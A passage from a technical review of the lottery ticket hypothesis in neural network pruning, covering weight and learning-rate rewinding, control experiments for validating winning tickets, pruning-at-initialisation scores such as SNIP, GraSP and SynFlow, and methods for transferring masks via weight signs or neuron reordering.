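Frankle and colleagues next ran the test on sub-networks, at the lowest density that still allowed full accuracy from some step k.

| Network | Sub-network's density | Dense network stable from | Sub-network stable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 16.8% | step 2,000 (3% of training) | step 500 (0.8%) |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1.5% | step 1,000 (1.6%) | step 1,000 (1.6%) |
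| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30% | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 30% | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

In all four cases, the sub-networks became stable and reached the dense network's accuracy at nearly the same rewinding point. The mask helped little at earlier points. With its weights reset to step 0, the ResNet-20 sub-network scored 88.5%, compared with 88.6% for a random mask and 88.8% for the original mask with new starting values. Except in Lenet, random masks and reinitialised sub-networks did not become stable or match the dense network's accuracy at any rewinding point.

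In their 2019 ImageNet experiments, Frankle and colleagues found that any amount of pruning reduced accuracy when they reset ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and SqueezeNet, a compact image network, to step 0. With rewinding, ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy at 30% density after a single pruning step, and at 20% density after repeated pruning with a return to epoch 6. SqueezeNet matched its dense version at 50% density when rewound to epoch 10 of 150, but its sub-networks could not learn at all when rewound too early.

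The importance of rewinding depends on the sub-network's density. Frankle and colleagues compared masks from repeated pruning with random masks across the whole range of densities for ResNet-20 and VGG-16. They counted a sub-network as matching the dense network if its accuracy came within 0.2 points.

| Which sub-networks match, given a suitable rewinding point | ResNet-20 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
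| Even those with random masks | above 80% density | above 16.8% |
| Only those from repeated pruning | 80% to 13.4% | 16.8% to 1.2% |
| None | below 13.4% | below 1.2% |

Sub-networks were stable and also reached full accuracy in only part of the middle range of densities, from 51.2% to 13.4% in ResNet-20 and from 6.9% to 1.5% in VGG-16.

Stability and full accuracy are strongly linked, but the link has limits. The lower learning rates and warmup that had produced winning tickets also made the sub-networks stable from step 0. Stable copies also make more similar predictions. Two copies of a ResNet-20 sub-network reset to step 0 disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images, while copies rewound to a stable point disagreed on about 350, a larger drop than their better accuracy can explain. However, dense networks reach full accuracy even though they are unstable at step 0, so a network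 with spare weights does not need stability. Lenet's random sub-networks are close to stable but less accurate than the dense network. Very sparse sub-networks therefore seem to need stability to reach full accuracy, but stability does not guarantee it.

### The revised hypothesis

The 2019 paper restated the hypothesis to allow for rewinding. Suppose a dense network reaches accuracy a after T steps. Then, under the hypothesis, there is a step k, much smaller than T, and a mask m that keeps a small fraction of the weights, such that the sub-network f(x; m ⊙ θₖ), which starts from the dense network's weights at step k, reaches at least accuracy a in at most T − k further steps.

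Setting k to zero gives the original hypothesis. For any larger k the claim is weaker, because the removed weights took part in the first k steps and so influenced the starting values of the remaining weights. Frankle and colleagues therefore stopped calling rewound sub-networks "winning tickets" and called them "matching" instead.

The experiments show that larger networks contain such sub-networks early in training, but do not rule out that they also exist at initialisation. Repeated magnitude pruning may fail to find them there, a possibility raised in the 2019 paper. Maene and colleagues reset large networks to θ₀ successfully, which makes this more plausible. However, they concluded that the search could not have found these tickets without first training the dense network, which limits the tickets' practical use.

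### Three ways to retrain after pruning

Rewinding is also useful to people who have no interest in the hypothesis and only want a smaller trained network. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three ways to recover the accuracy that pruning costs:

- **Fine-tuning** continues from the final trained weights at a small, fixed learning rate, usually the last one in the original schedule.
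- **Weight rewinding** returns the surviving weights to their values from t epochs before the end and repeats those t epochs with the original learning rates.
- **Learning-rate rewinding** keeps the final weights but repeats the learning rates of the last t epochs.

One of their networks, ResNet-56, trains on CIFAR-10 for 182 epochs. Its learning rate is 0.1 for the first 91 epochs, 0.01 for the next 45 and 0.001 for the last 46. The methods differ as follows when retraining lasts 91 epochs.

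| Method | Weights at the start of retraining | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | from epoch 182 | 0.001 throughout |
| Weight rewinding | from epoch 91 | 0.01 for 45 epochs, then 0.001 for 46 |
| Learning-rate rewinding | from epoch 182 | 0.01 for 45 epochs, then 0.001 for 46 |

"Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning" reports experiments on ResNet-56, two larger ResNets on ImageNet and GNMT, an English-to-German translation model with 165 million weights. With the best retraining time for each method, weight rewinding was more accurate than fine-tuning on every network, and learning-rate rewinding was at least as accurate as weight rewinding. The differences were small at moderate sparsity and grew as more weights were pruned. For the same amount of retraining, both kinds of rewinding beat fine-tuning when retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original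 training time. Weight rewinding lost its advantage when it reset the weights to their values at the start of training, as the instability results would predict.

Learning-rate rewinding gives the best accuracy and needs no saved weights from earlier in training. Renda and colleagues pruned 20% of ResNet-50's remaining weights per round, retraining for the full 90 epochs each time, and reached about 17% density with no loss of accuracy, which they believed was a record at the time. This took eight rounds, or 720 epochs of retraining. A rival method reached a slightly higher density with 376 epochs, not counting the computation used to find its settings. Renda and colleagues did not investigate why returning to a higher learning rate helps.

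Fine-tuning is the simplest method and can take the least compute. *Reproducibility Study* (2021), which repeated the comparison, used 72,000 fine-tuning iterations to match the other methods, but noted that a practical application would need fewer because the network converges much faster.

Of the three methods, only weight rewinding bears on the lottery ticket hypothesis, because fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding start from fully trained weights. A sub-network rewound to an early step could, in principle, have trained alone from that step onward. Weight rewinding came close to the accuracy of learning-rate rewinding in most tests, falling behind mainly on GNMT at high sparsity, even though it discards most of the training and keeps the mask. Renda and colleagues took this as evidence that the mask is a valuable product of pruning.

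### What recent work adds

Rewinding is still the standard that new methods have to meet. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, write that, to their knowledge, no pruning method gives better accuracy than rewinding across all sparsities, provided that the rewinding point is late enough. Their own method finds a mask with much less computation, but for ResNet-20 it still needs to start from weights that have had 3,000 steps (7.5 epochs) of dense training.

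Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested whether SGD noise causes early instability. They trained two copies of a network on identical data in the same order, and the only difference was a one-time change to the weights of one copy. In ResNet-20, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier between the final networks, while the same change made 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect. The early network is therefore sensitive to small disturbances in general, and shuffled data is only one source of them. Reordering the units of one copy to match the other did not lower the barrier, which suggests that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its units in a different order.

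They also found that more training does not always increase stability. They fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five language tasks, the most heavily pretrained version had the largest barriers. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in some tests of OLMo, a larger language model. The rule that a slightly later starting point is safer comes from image networks trained from scratch and may not hold for pretrained language models.

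Oh, Baik and Lee (2025), in *Find A Winning Sign*, object that rewinding avoids the original problem, since a rewound sub-network no longer starts from initialisation. They tried to transfer the benefit of pruning to any fresh random network. Their mask records which weights survive and whether each one ended up positive or negative. If a weight marked positive draws the random value −0.4, for example, it starts at +0.4.

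The weight signs from ordinary learning-rate rewinding were not enough, because the trained settings of the normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers, also carried information. Oh and colleagues therefore changed the pruning runs so that the result depended less on those settings. On ImageNet, a newly initialised ResNet-50 with the resulting signed mask reached 74.65% accuracy at 27% density and 73.65% at 14%, against 75.26% for the dense network. Both results are slightly below the dense network's accuracy, so they don't meet the strict condition that a ticket must match it. The signs also come from a trained network, so the sub-network starts with some of the results of training.

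Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied the role of initial weights in a network small enough to interpret directly. The network learns to detect whether any of several groups of four yes-or-no inputs is entirely "yes". In one run, the trained dense network scored 97.8%. Keeping only a quarter of its weights, at their trained values, lowered the score to 72.5%. Resetting those same weights to their initial values gave 85.6% before retraining and 96.3% after. Removing the other weights had moved the units closer to the patterns they needed to detect. After retraining, some patterns appeared in different units than before, so the initial weights helped the network rebuild the computation but didn't determine which units would perform each part. Bebchuk and Shavit caution that their account may not extend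 to larger networks or less clear-cut tasks.

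## Checking that a sub-network is a winning ticket

A sub-network can match the dense network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to its starting values. The dense network may be so large that almost any tenth of its weights could match its accuracy, or so poorly trained that its accuracy is easy to match. To distinguish these cases from a real winning ticket, researchers train altered copies of the sub-network and compare the results.

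### The test, step by step

1. Fix the dense baseline. Tune the learning rate and the length of training until the dense network stops improving.
2. Fix a training budget for every sub-network, in epochs or in total computation, before looking at any results.
3. Search for the mask, reset the weights to θ₀ and train the ticket.
4. Train the controls at the same density and on the same budget, each at the learning rate that suits it best.
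5. Repeat everything from several random starts, and check that the gaps are larger than the differences between runs.

An invented example shows how the controls differ. A network has 1,000 weights in layer 1 and 9,000 in layer 2, and pruning has found a ticket with 500 weights in each layer, an overall density of 10%.

| Sub-network | Kept in layer 1 | Kept in layer 2 | Which connections | Starting values |
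|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | 500 | 500 | Chosen by pruning | Original |
| Same mask, reinitialised | 500 | 500 | Chosen by pruning | New random values |
| Mask shuffled inside each layer | 500 | 500 | Random | Original |
| Random mask | About 100 | About 900 | Random | Original |

If the reinitialised copy does as well as the ticket, the original starting values don't help, although the mask may still be useful. If the shuffled mask does as well, only the number of connections kept in each layer matters. If even the random mask does as well, the dense network was larger than it needed to be. Beating only the random mask is weak evidence for a ticket, because the two differ in how many connections each layer keeps as well as in which ones.

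Ma and colleagues also compare the ticket with a narrower dense network that has the same depth and number of weights. If the dense network is just as accurate, the sparse one is unnecessary.

### The dispute over new random values

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues argued that a pruned network usually needs only its shape from the dense network. They suspected that earlier comparisons had given networks trained from scratch too little training, because a pruned network does fewer calculations per epoch and so gets less computation over the same number of epochs. They therefore trained each pruned network from scratch twice, once for as many epochs as the dense network and once with about as much computation. If pruning halved the calculations per epoch, the second run lasted 320 epochs instead of 160.

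Li and colleagues had trained a pruned ResNet-56 from scratch and got an error of 8.69%. New runs had an error of 7.46% with equal epochs and 6.95% with equal computation, compared with 7.33% for fine-tuning.

That experiment removed whole filters, but the lottery ticket experiments remove individual weights. Results were more mixed when individual weights were removed. On CIFAR-10, VGG-19 at 95% sparsity reached 93.2% accuracy when trained from new random values for as many epochs as the dense network, and 93.6% when trained with as much computation. The dense network reached 93.5%. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 at 60% sparsity reached 73.7% and 74.9% under the same two conditions, while fine-tuning gave 76.1%.

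Liu, Sun and colleagues also tested tickets directly, pruning in a single step on CIFAR-10. These are some of their results.

| Network and sparsity | Learning rate | Dense network | Ticket | Same mask, new values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 80% | 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.1 | 93.8% | 93.2% | 93.1% |
| VGG-16, 95% | 0.01 | 92.7% | 92.6% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.1 | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
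| ResNet-50, 80% | 0.01 | 91.1% | 90.9% | 89.7% |

Resetting the weights to their original initial values helped only at the low learning rate, where the dense networks were also less accurate than at the high rate. At 95% sparsity, the VGG-16 ticket trained at the low rate reached 92.6% accuracy, below the 93.1% of a reinitialised network trained at the high rate. In networks pruned by whole filters, the original values did not help at either rate.

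Frankle and Carbin replied that both findings could be right at different sparsities. Their own runs confirmed that VGG-19 could still match the dense network after losing up to 80% of its weights and being retrained from new random values. Beyond that point, they wrote, the starting values matter. With warmup they found winning tickets in VGG-19 at up to 98.5% sparsity, and the reinitialised versions were much less accurate. They argued that a heavily over-parameterised network can tolerate new starting values until pruning has removed its spare capacity.

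The reply holds for VGG-19, although the boundary seems to lie above 80% sparsity, since the network in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* still performed well at 95%. It doesn't hold for ResNet-50. At a learning rate of 0.1 and 95% sparsity, the ticket reached 88.8% accuracy and the reinitialised copy 88.6%, both almost five points below the dense network. Further pruning lowered both accuracies without opening a gap between them.

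### What happens when the mask is shuffled

In *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, Su, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested whether the mask holds any information, using tickets reset to step 0. In one check, they searched for the mask using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the resulting sub-network on the real CIFAR-10 data. In the other, they shuffled the mask within each layer. Neither change lowered the accuracy of one-shot tickets in ResNet-32 or VGG-19. Repeated pruning gave similar results, except that searching on the scrambled data lowered VGG-19's accuracy somewhat.

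If only the number of weights per layer matters, it should be possible to skip the search. Su and colleagues noticed that pruning tends to keep a smaller share of the weights in deeper layers, so they wrote a simple rule that does the same. In a ResNet with L layers, the density of layer l, meaning the share of its weights that are kept, is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1). With 32 layers, the formula gives 1,056 for layer 1, 306 for layer 16 and 6 for layer 31. They scaled these numbers to reach the target overall density, fixed the density of the final fully connected layer at 30%, and chose which connections to keep at random. For VGG they used a steeper version of the rule.

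| CIFAR-10 accuracy | Dense network | One-shot ticket | Random mask, densities from the rule | Random mask, equal densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 90% sparsity | 93.7% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| VGG-19, 95% | 93.7% | 93.4% | 93.4% | 89.8% |
| VGG-19, 98% | 93.7% | 10.0% | 92.5% | 86.3% |
| ResNet-32, 90% | 94.6% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 91.8% |
| ResNet-32, 98% | 94.6% | 88.9% | 89.1% | 86.5% |

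The random masks with well-chosen layer densities did as well as the tickets or better. The 10% score is no better than guessing, which Su and colleagues attribute to pruning that left some layers with few or no weights. In the last column, spreading the same number of weights evenly across layers lowered VGG-19's accuracy by 2.5 points at 90% sparsity and about 6 points at 98%. A paper that compares its ticket only with an evenly spread random mask could therefore report a large gain that comes entirely from the layer densities.

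These results are limited evidence about true winning tickets. Su and colleagues trained at an initial learning rate of 0.1, where Frankle and Carbin had already failed to find winning tickets, and their ResNet-32 "tickets" are at least two points less accurate than the dense network. The checks do show that, under standard training, resetting to step 0 discards whatever information the search found about individual weights.

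The results differ when the weights keep some of their training. Su and colleagues also tested learning-rate rewinding, which starts from the final trained weights, and ResNet-32 reached 94.1% accuracy at 90% sparsity. Shuffling the trained values among the surviving connections in each layer lowered accuracy to 92.4%, and choosing the mask with only half the training data lowered it to 93.0%. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) likewise found in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* that shuffling lowers accuracy with masks chosen after training, but not with masks chosen before it.

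### When the share kept in each layer is enough

Layer densities matter most when layers differ greatly in size, as in VGG-19, which has a tiny first layer. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* reports that pruning gave VGG very uneven densities, and that these worked better than equal densities even when copied from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 to VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In some ResNets and DenseNets (another family of image networks), pruning left nearly equal densities and had little advantage over making them exactly equal.

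A rule that researchers often use for random masks, called ERK, takes account of layer size directly. It sets the density of a convolutional layer in proportion to

(n_in + n_out + w + h) / (n_in × n_out × w × h),

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output channels and w and h are the width and height of the filters. For the first layer of VGG-19, with 3 input channels and 64 filters of 3 by 3, this is 73/1,728, or about 0.042. For the last convolutional layer, with 512 channels on each side, it is 1,030/2,359,296, or about 0.0004. The first layer therefore keeps a share nearly 100 times as large, up to the limit of keeping everything.

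The size of the whole network also affects how well random masks work. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Random Pruning*, trained randomly masked ResNets of different depths on CIFAR-10. ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 could hardly match their dense versions even with only 10% or 20% of the weights removed. ResNet-56 and ResNet-110 could match theirs with 60–70% removed, and widening ResNet-20 had a similar effect. In the largest networks, even giving every layer the same density worked about as well as ERK.

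On ImageNet, a randomly masked Wide ResNet-50 beat the dense one under one of the layer-density settings tested. But the sparse network trained for 100 epochs and the dense one for 90, which slightly favours the sparse network.

A short calculation suggests why size helps. Suppose any of k connections could carry a signal that a network needs to pass through a layer. A random mask with sparsity s removes all k of them with probability sᵏ. To have a 99% chance that at least one survives, the layer needs 7 such connections at 50% sparsity, 44 at 90% and 459 at 99%. In *Why Random Pruning Is All We Need to Start Sparse*, Gadhikar, Mukherjee and Burkholz (2022) similarly prove that a randomly masked network can approximate any target network if it is wider by a factor of 1/log(1/s), and that this extra width is also necessary for random networks with three layers. The factor is about ten times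 larger at 99% sparsity than at 90%, which fits the drop in random masks' performance at high sparsity.

Individual weights should matter most in small networks at high sparsity, and two recent studies fit this. Arora and Teuscher compared their tickets for ResNet-20 with copies that had shuffled masks, and with copies that kept the weights their method had rated least useful. The tickets consistently performed better, most clearly at high sparsity. Nearly all the methods they tested gave similar layer densities, so densities alone are unlikely to explain the differences between those methods. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same controls for networks that learn a range of likely values for each weight instead of a single number. Tickets again outperformed the reinitialised and shuffled versions, by the widest margin in a small vision transformer, though the paper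 also describes layer densities as crucial.

### Weak baselines, low learning rates and short runs

A ticket can pass every control and still fail, because the controls don't test whether the dense network was trained well. In Ma and colleagues' short run of ResNet-20 at a low learning rate, the ticket came within a point of the dense network's accuracy and beat its reinitialised copy by almost seven points. But the same dense network reaches 92.3% when trained for 160 epochs at a learning rate of 0.1, about five points more than the ticket.

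The low learning rate and the short run had both made the dense network easier to match, and the low rate had also favoured the original starting values by keeping the weights close to them. Ma and colleagues distinguish a "Jackpot" ticket, which matches the best accuracy the dense network can reach with any training recipe, from a "secondary prize" ticket, which matches the dense network only at the same learning rate, even if that rate is poor. The reinitialised copy is also trained at its best learning rate. Their margin is half a point on CIFAR-10, 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on ImageNet. They found secondary prizes in most networks they tested on the small datasets, but neither kind of ticket in ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

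A ticket might do better if its final training used a different learning rate from the search. Ma and colleagues tested this with ResNet-20 at 91.4% sparsity. They searched for masks at a learning rate of 0.1, then trained the sub-network at four learning rates. Its accuracy never exceeded 87.4%, while the dense network reached 92.4%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that a Jackpot ticket needs a network of the right size. If the network is too small for the task, pruning lowers accuracy, and if it is too large, new starting values work just as well as the original ones. VGG-16 fell into the second group, because at 91.4% sparsity the reinitialised copy came within half a point of the ticket. Heavier pruning seems to change that, since in the earlier learning-rate comparison the VGG-16 ticket with warmup clearly beat its reinitialised copy at 98.5% sparsity. That ticket was half a point less accurate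 than the best dense VGG-16, right at the edge of Ma and colleagues' margin.

### A checklist for reading a claim

- Is the dense network as accurate as the same architecture usually gets? On CIFAR-10, a dense ResNet-20 well below 92% suggests a weak training recipe.
- Did the dense network, the ticket and each control get enough training and a suitable learning rate?
- Do the surviving weights restart from step 0, from a later step or from their trained values? Only the first can support the original hypothesis.
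- Does the paper report a reinitialised copy and a mask shuffled inside each layer, as well as a random mask?
- How many weights does the random mask keep in each layer?
- Is the sparsity high enough that random masks fail?
- How large a shortfall still counts as "matching", and is the ticket's lead over the controls larger than the spread between repeated runs?

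## Finding a mask at lower cost

Finding a ticket by repeated pruning requires training the dense network and then a series of smaller ones. If training compute fell in proportion to the weights that remain, which is a generous assumption, eleven rounds that each prune 20% of the remaining weights would take as much compute as 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … ≈ 4.6 dense trainings. Each training of the resulting ticket, at 8.6% density, would save 0.91 of a dense training, so the savings would match the compute spent on the search at the fifth use. This holds for any number of rounds, because n rounds take the compute of 5 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ) dense trainings and each use of the ticket saves 1 − 0.8ⁿ.

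Training the same ticket five times on the same data has little point, since it gives nearly the same network each time. Researchers have therefore tried to find the mask before training or early in it, to let the mask change while a sparse network trains, and to move a finished mask to a new random start. (Reusing a mask on new data is another way to spread the cost.)

### Choosing the mask before training

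The search that takes the least compute would score every weight of the untrained network and remove the low-scoring weights in one step. Besides plain magnitude, the best-known scores are SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow.

SNIP runs some training examples through the network, computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to each weight w, and gives the weight a score of |g × w|. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w and the loss by about −g × w, so the score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were removed.

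GraSP scores each weight by how removing it would affect the network's gradients. The score is −w × h, where w is the weight and h is its entry in the product of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives and the gradient. A high score means that removing the weight would make the gradients larger overall. GraSP removes the weights with the highest scores, on the theory that larger gradients help a sparse network learn.

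With invented numbers, the three rules disagree about which of three weights to remove:

| Weight | w | g | h | Magnitude | SNIP | GraSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 (removed) |
| B | −0.1 | −3 | −2 | 0.1 (removed) | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 (removed) | −0.15 |

SynFlow uses no data. It takes the absolute value of every weight, then scores each weight by multiplying the weights along every path from input to output that uses it and adding up the products. Suppose hidden unit U has incoming weights 0.5 and −0.2 and an outgoing weight of 2, while unit V has one incoming weight of 0.4 and an outgoing weight of 0.1. The −0.2 scores 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, but the 0.4 scores only 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, because it feeds V, which barely affects the output. SynFlow removes weights over 100 small rounds and recomputes the scores each time. Once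 V loses its incoming weight, its outgoing weight scores zero and is removed too.

In *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, Frankle and colleagues compared these methods with random masks and with magnitude pruning after training. They used ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. They pruned the trained networks in a single step, so that the early methods were not compared with one that needs many rounds of training. They then trained every pruned network for the full schedule. The table shows the highest sparsity at which each method matched the dense network.

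| Network | Random mask | SynFlow | SNIP | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 20% | 59% | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18 | 20% | 79% | 89.3% | 96.5% |

On ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, none of the early pruning methods matched the dense network's accuracy at higher sparsities than random masks did. Pruning after training matched it up to 73.8% sparsity on ResNet-20 and 67.2% on ResNet-50.

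No early method was best on every network. Magnitude pruning, which before training compares only the sizes of random initial weights, did best on ResNet-20. On VGG-16 it was at most 0.4 points of accuracy behind the best early method, and GraSP was at most 0.9 behind. On ResNet-18 the largest gaps were 2.1 points for magnitude pruning and 2.6 for GraSP.

The control experiments were stronger evidence against the early masks than the accuracy gaps were. Shuffling each mask within its layers did no harm and sometimes helped, and drawing new random starting values also did no harm. The only useful information in the early masks was therefore how many weights each layer kept. Magnitude pruning, for example, relies on the usual starting values having different spreads in layers of different sizes. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, magnitude pruning did no better than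 a random mask.

"Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization: Why Are We Missing the Mark?" also inverted the scores, keeping the weights that each method ranked as least important. Accuracy fell, as expected, for SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, but stayed the same for GraSP, which casts doubt on the theory behind GraSP. At the highest sparsity where pruning after training still matched full accuracy, SynFlow had removed every weight from 52% of VGG-16's channels and 69% of ResNet-18's, while magnitude pruning had done so to less than 1%. Shuffling the positions of the surviving weights within each layer spread them across more channels, which explains why it sometimes raised SynFlow's accuracy.

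*One Loop, Two Gains* later tested three such scores in active learning, where a network trains repeatedly as people label more examples. All three beat random masks but still fell moderately short of the dense network.

### Choosing the mask early in training

If the scores fail because an untrained network holds too little information, a short period of dense training might fix them. Frankle and colleagues tested this by pruning at later and later steps. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all improved, and their masks became sensitive to shuffling and new starting values, as masks chosen after training are. On ResNet-20, however, magnitude pruning did not match the accuracy of a ticket rewound to step 1,000, whose mask comes from the end of training, until step 25,000. On VGG-16, it took until step 26,000 to match a ticket from step 2,000. Good sub-networks exist early in training, but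 the information needed to identify them seems to become available only much later.

Early-bird tickets, which Haoran You and colleagues proposed in 2020, remove whole channels, the outputs of individual filters, after about 20 epochs of dense training. The training program computes a trial mask after each epoch and stops when successive masks barely differ. If the masks from epochs 19 and 20 differ on 6 of 200 channels, for example, the distance between them is 3%. In a 160-epoch schedule, a 20-epoch search takes an eighth of the computation of a full dense training run, far less than repeated pruning. Frankle and colleagues point out that the results are hard to compare with those for SNIP or ordinary tickets, because the method prunes channels instead of weights and does so later.

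Arora and Teuscher replace the one-off scores with a search. After briefly training the dense network, they freeze the weights and give each one a probability of being kept. They adjust these probabilities by gradient descent while holding the network to the target sparsity, and the mask keeps the weights with the highest probabilities. Unlike SNIP, which scores each weight as if all the others were kept, this search evaluates the mask as a whole.

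### Using less data

Training on fewer examples may also save computation. In *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet*, Paul and colleagues studied how much data a network needs in the short dense phase before the rewinding point. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 (a larger set of similar images) and ranked examples by difficulty, measured as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the right answer early in training, averaged over several networks. With three classes, a prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) for an image of the first class scores √(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.37, and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) scores about 1.21.

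Training on a small random subset of the data gave as good a starting point as training on all of it for the same number of steps. The subsets ranged from 4.1% of CIFAR-100 to 28.4% of CINIC-10. Training on only the easiest examples did better still. On CIFAR-10, 200 steps on these examples gave as good a starting point as the usual 400 steps. Training on the hardest examples made the starting point worse. When Paul and colleagues gave 10% or 50% of the images random labels, random subsets stopped working but the easiest examples still worked, probably because mislabelled images tend to look hard.

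The saving is tiny, though, because it applies only to a few hundred steps at the start, and the rounds of full training that follow take as much compute as before. The experiment is more useful for understanding what a network needs to learn first than for finding a mask with less compute.

### Letting the mask change during training

RigL, which Evci and colleagues published in 2020, changes the mask during training instead of choosing a final one in advance. The network is equally sparse from the start of training to the end. At intervals, the training program removes the active weights with the smallest absolute values and activates the same number of missing connections, choosing those whose gradients have the largest absolute values. Suppose the active weights include 0.9 and 0.05, and two missing connections have gradients of 0.01 and −0.7. The program removes the 0.05 weight and activates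 the connection with gradient −0.7, which starts from zero.

*Sign-In to the Lottery* (Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025) reports that RigL reached 73.8% accuracy with ResNet-50 on ImageNet at 90% sparsity, compared with 71.6% for a fixed random mask. In the active-learning tests of *One Loop, Two Gains*, RigL also beat the dense network once many labelled examples were available.

RigL still requires some dense computation, because it uses gradients for the missing connections to choose which ones to activate. According to Frankle and colleagues, Evci and colleagues had to train with RigL for five times the usual length to match pruning after training. On hardware that skips every zero, each step at 10% density would take a tenth of the computation, so the longer run would still halve the total, but at 20% density there would be no saving.

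RigL also does not produce a reusable mask. When Gadhikar and colleagues applied its final mask to a network with new random weights and trained that network from scratch, it reached 71.9% accuracy, about the same as with a random mask.

### Carrying a mask to a new random start by signs

Masks on large networks generally fail in this way. Gadhikar and colleagues investigated whether the missing factor was the signs of the weights. They took the final masks from three methods that use dense information during training: RigL, AC/DC (which alternates dense and sparse phases) and STR (which gradually shrinks small weights to zero). They then retrained each masked ResNet-50 from several different sets of starting weights.

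| Start, at 90% sparsity on ImageNet | AC/DC | RigL | STR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method's own training run | 74.7% | 73.8% | 73.7% |
| Its mask and final signs, with random sizes | 74.9% | 73.7% | 73.8% |
| Its mask and its signs from epoch 10, with random sizes | 74.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Its mask and final sizes, with random signs | 70.9% | 72.4% | 68.4% |
| Its mask, with new random values | 70.6% | 71.9% | 68.4% |

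Using the right signs for the weights recovered all of the lost accuracy, while using only the right sizes recovered almost none. About half of the weights changed sign during training, as expected by chance. Most of these had switched by epoch 10, and the signs stayed largely stable after that.

Sparse networks have trouble learning these signs, and Gadhikar and colleagues prove why in a model with one hidden unit. The unit has an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a, and both must be positive in the correct solution. If a starts negative, ordinary training pushes both towards zero together. Each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, so both stall there and a never becomes positive. Their method, Sign-In, writes every weight as a product of two trainable numbers, which lets a move faster than w and cross zero before they stall. But if w starts negative, the unit switches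 off as w reaches zero and the gradients disappear. They prove that no smooth rewriting of the weights can fix this case, whereas extra incoming weights, as in a dense network, can.

Sign-In closes only part of the accuracy gap between random masks and AC/DC. With a random mask at 90% sparsity, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 71.6% to 72.2%, 2.6 points below AC/DC. At 95% sparsity, it raised accuracy from 68.7% to 69.4%, compared with 72.6% for AC/DC.

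The signed masks of Oh and colleagues come closest to the goal, since they work on any fresh random network. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 stayed within two percentage points of its dense version's accuracy at 14% density. At 21% density, MLP-Mixer, an image network without convolutions, came within 0.4 points, while the compact MobileNetV2 fell 3.4 points short. Signs from ordinary learning-rate rewinding did worse. With them, a new ResNet-50 reached 73.2% at 27% density, 1.9 points below the sparse network that supplied the signs. To make the signs depend less on the normalisation layers, Oh and colleagues repeatedly mixed those layers' parameters with their untrained values during pruning. The three methods that Gadhikar and colleagues tested needed no such step. The two groups used different pruning methods and may also have handled normalisation differently, so it isn't clear how general either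 result is.

This search takes less compute than the original procedure because each round on ImageNet lasts only five epochs. If each round removes the usual 20% of the remaining weights, reaching 14% density takes about nine rounds, or 65 epochs including the 20 of warm-up. The sparse network then trains for another 120 epochs. The total is still more than one dense training, unless several networks share the signed mask.

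### Carrying a mask over by reordering neurons

Adnan, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Training from Random Initialization*, offer another explanation for why masks don't transfer. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, leaves a network's function unchanged, so two networks trained from different random starts can learn similar features in different units. If unit 1 of network A learns the feature that unit 2 learns in network B, A's mask keeps the wrong connections in B.

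They trained dense networks A and B, found a mask for A by repeated pruning, and paired the units with the most similar outputs on the same images. They then rearranged A's mask to match the pairing and applied it to B's weights from earlier in training. These results are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with both networks rewound to epoch 25 of 80.

| Sparsity | A's mask on A (the ticket) | A's mask on B | A's mask on B, reordered |
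|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| 90% | 70.7% | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| 95% | 68.1% | 60.8% | 62.8% |

Reordering recovered a little over a quarter of the lost accuracy at each sparsity. On CIFAR-10 it did better in wider networks. In a ResNet-20 with 16 times the usual width, at 90% sparsity, it recovered nearly all of a half-point loss. Adnan and colleagues attribute the difference to the pairing, which is approximate but becomes more accurate as networks widen.

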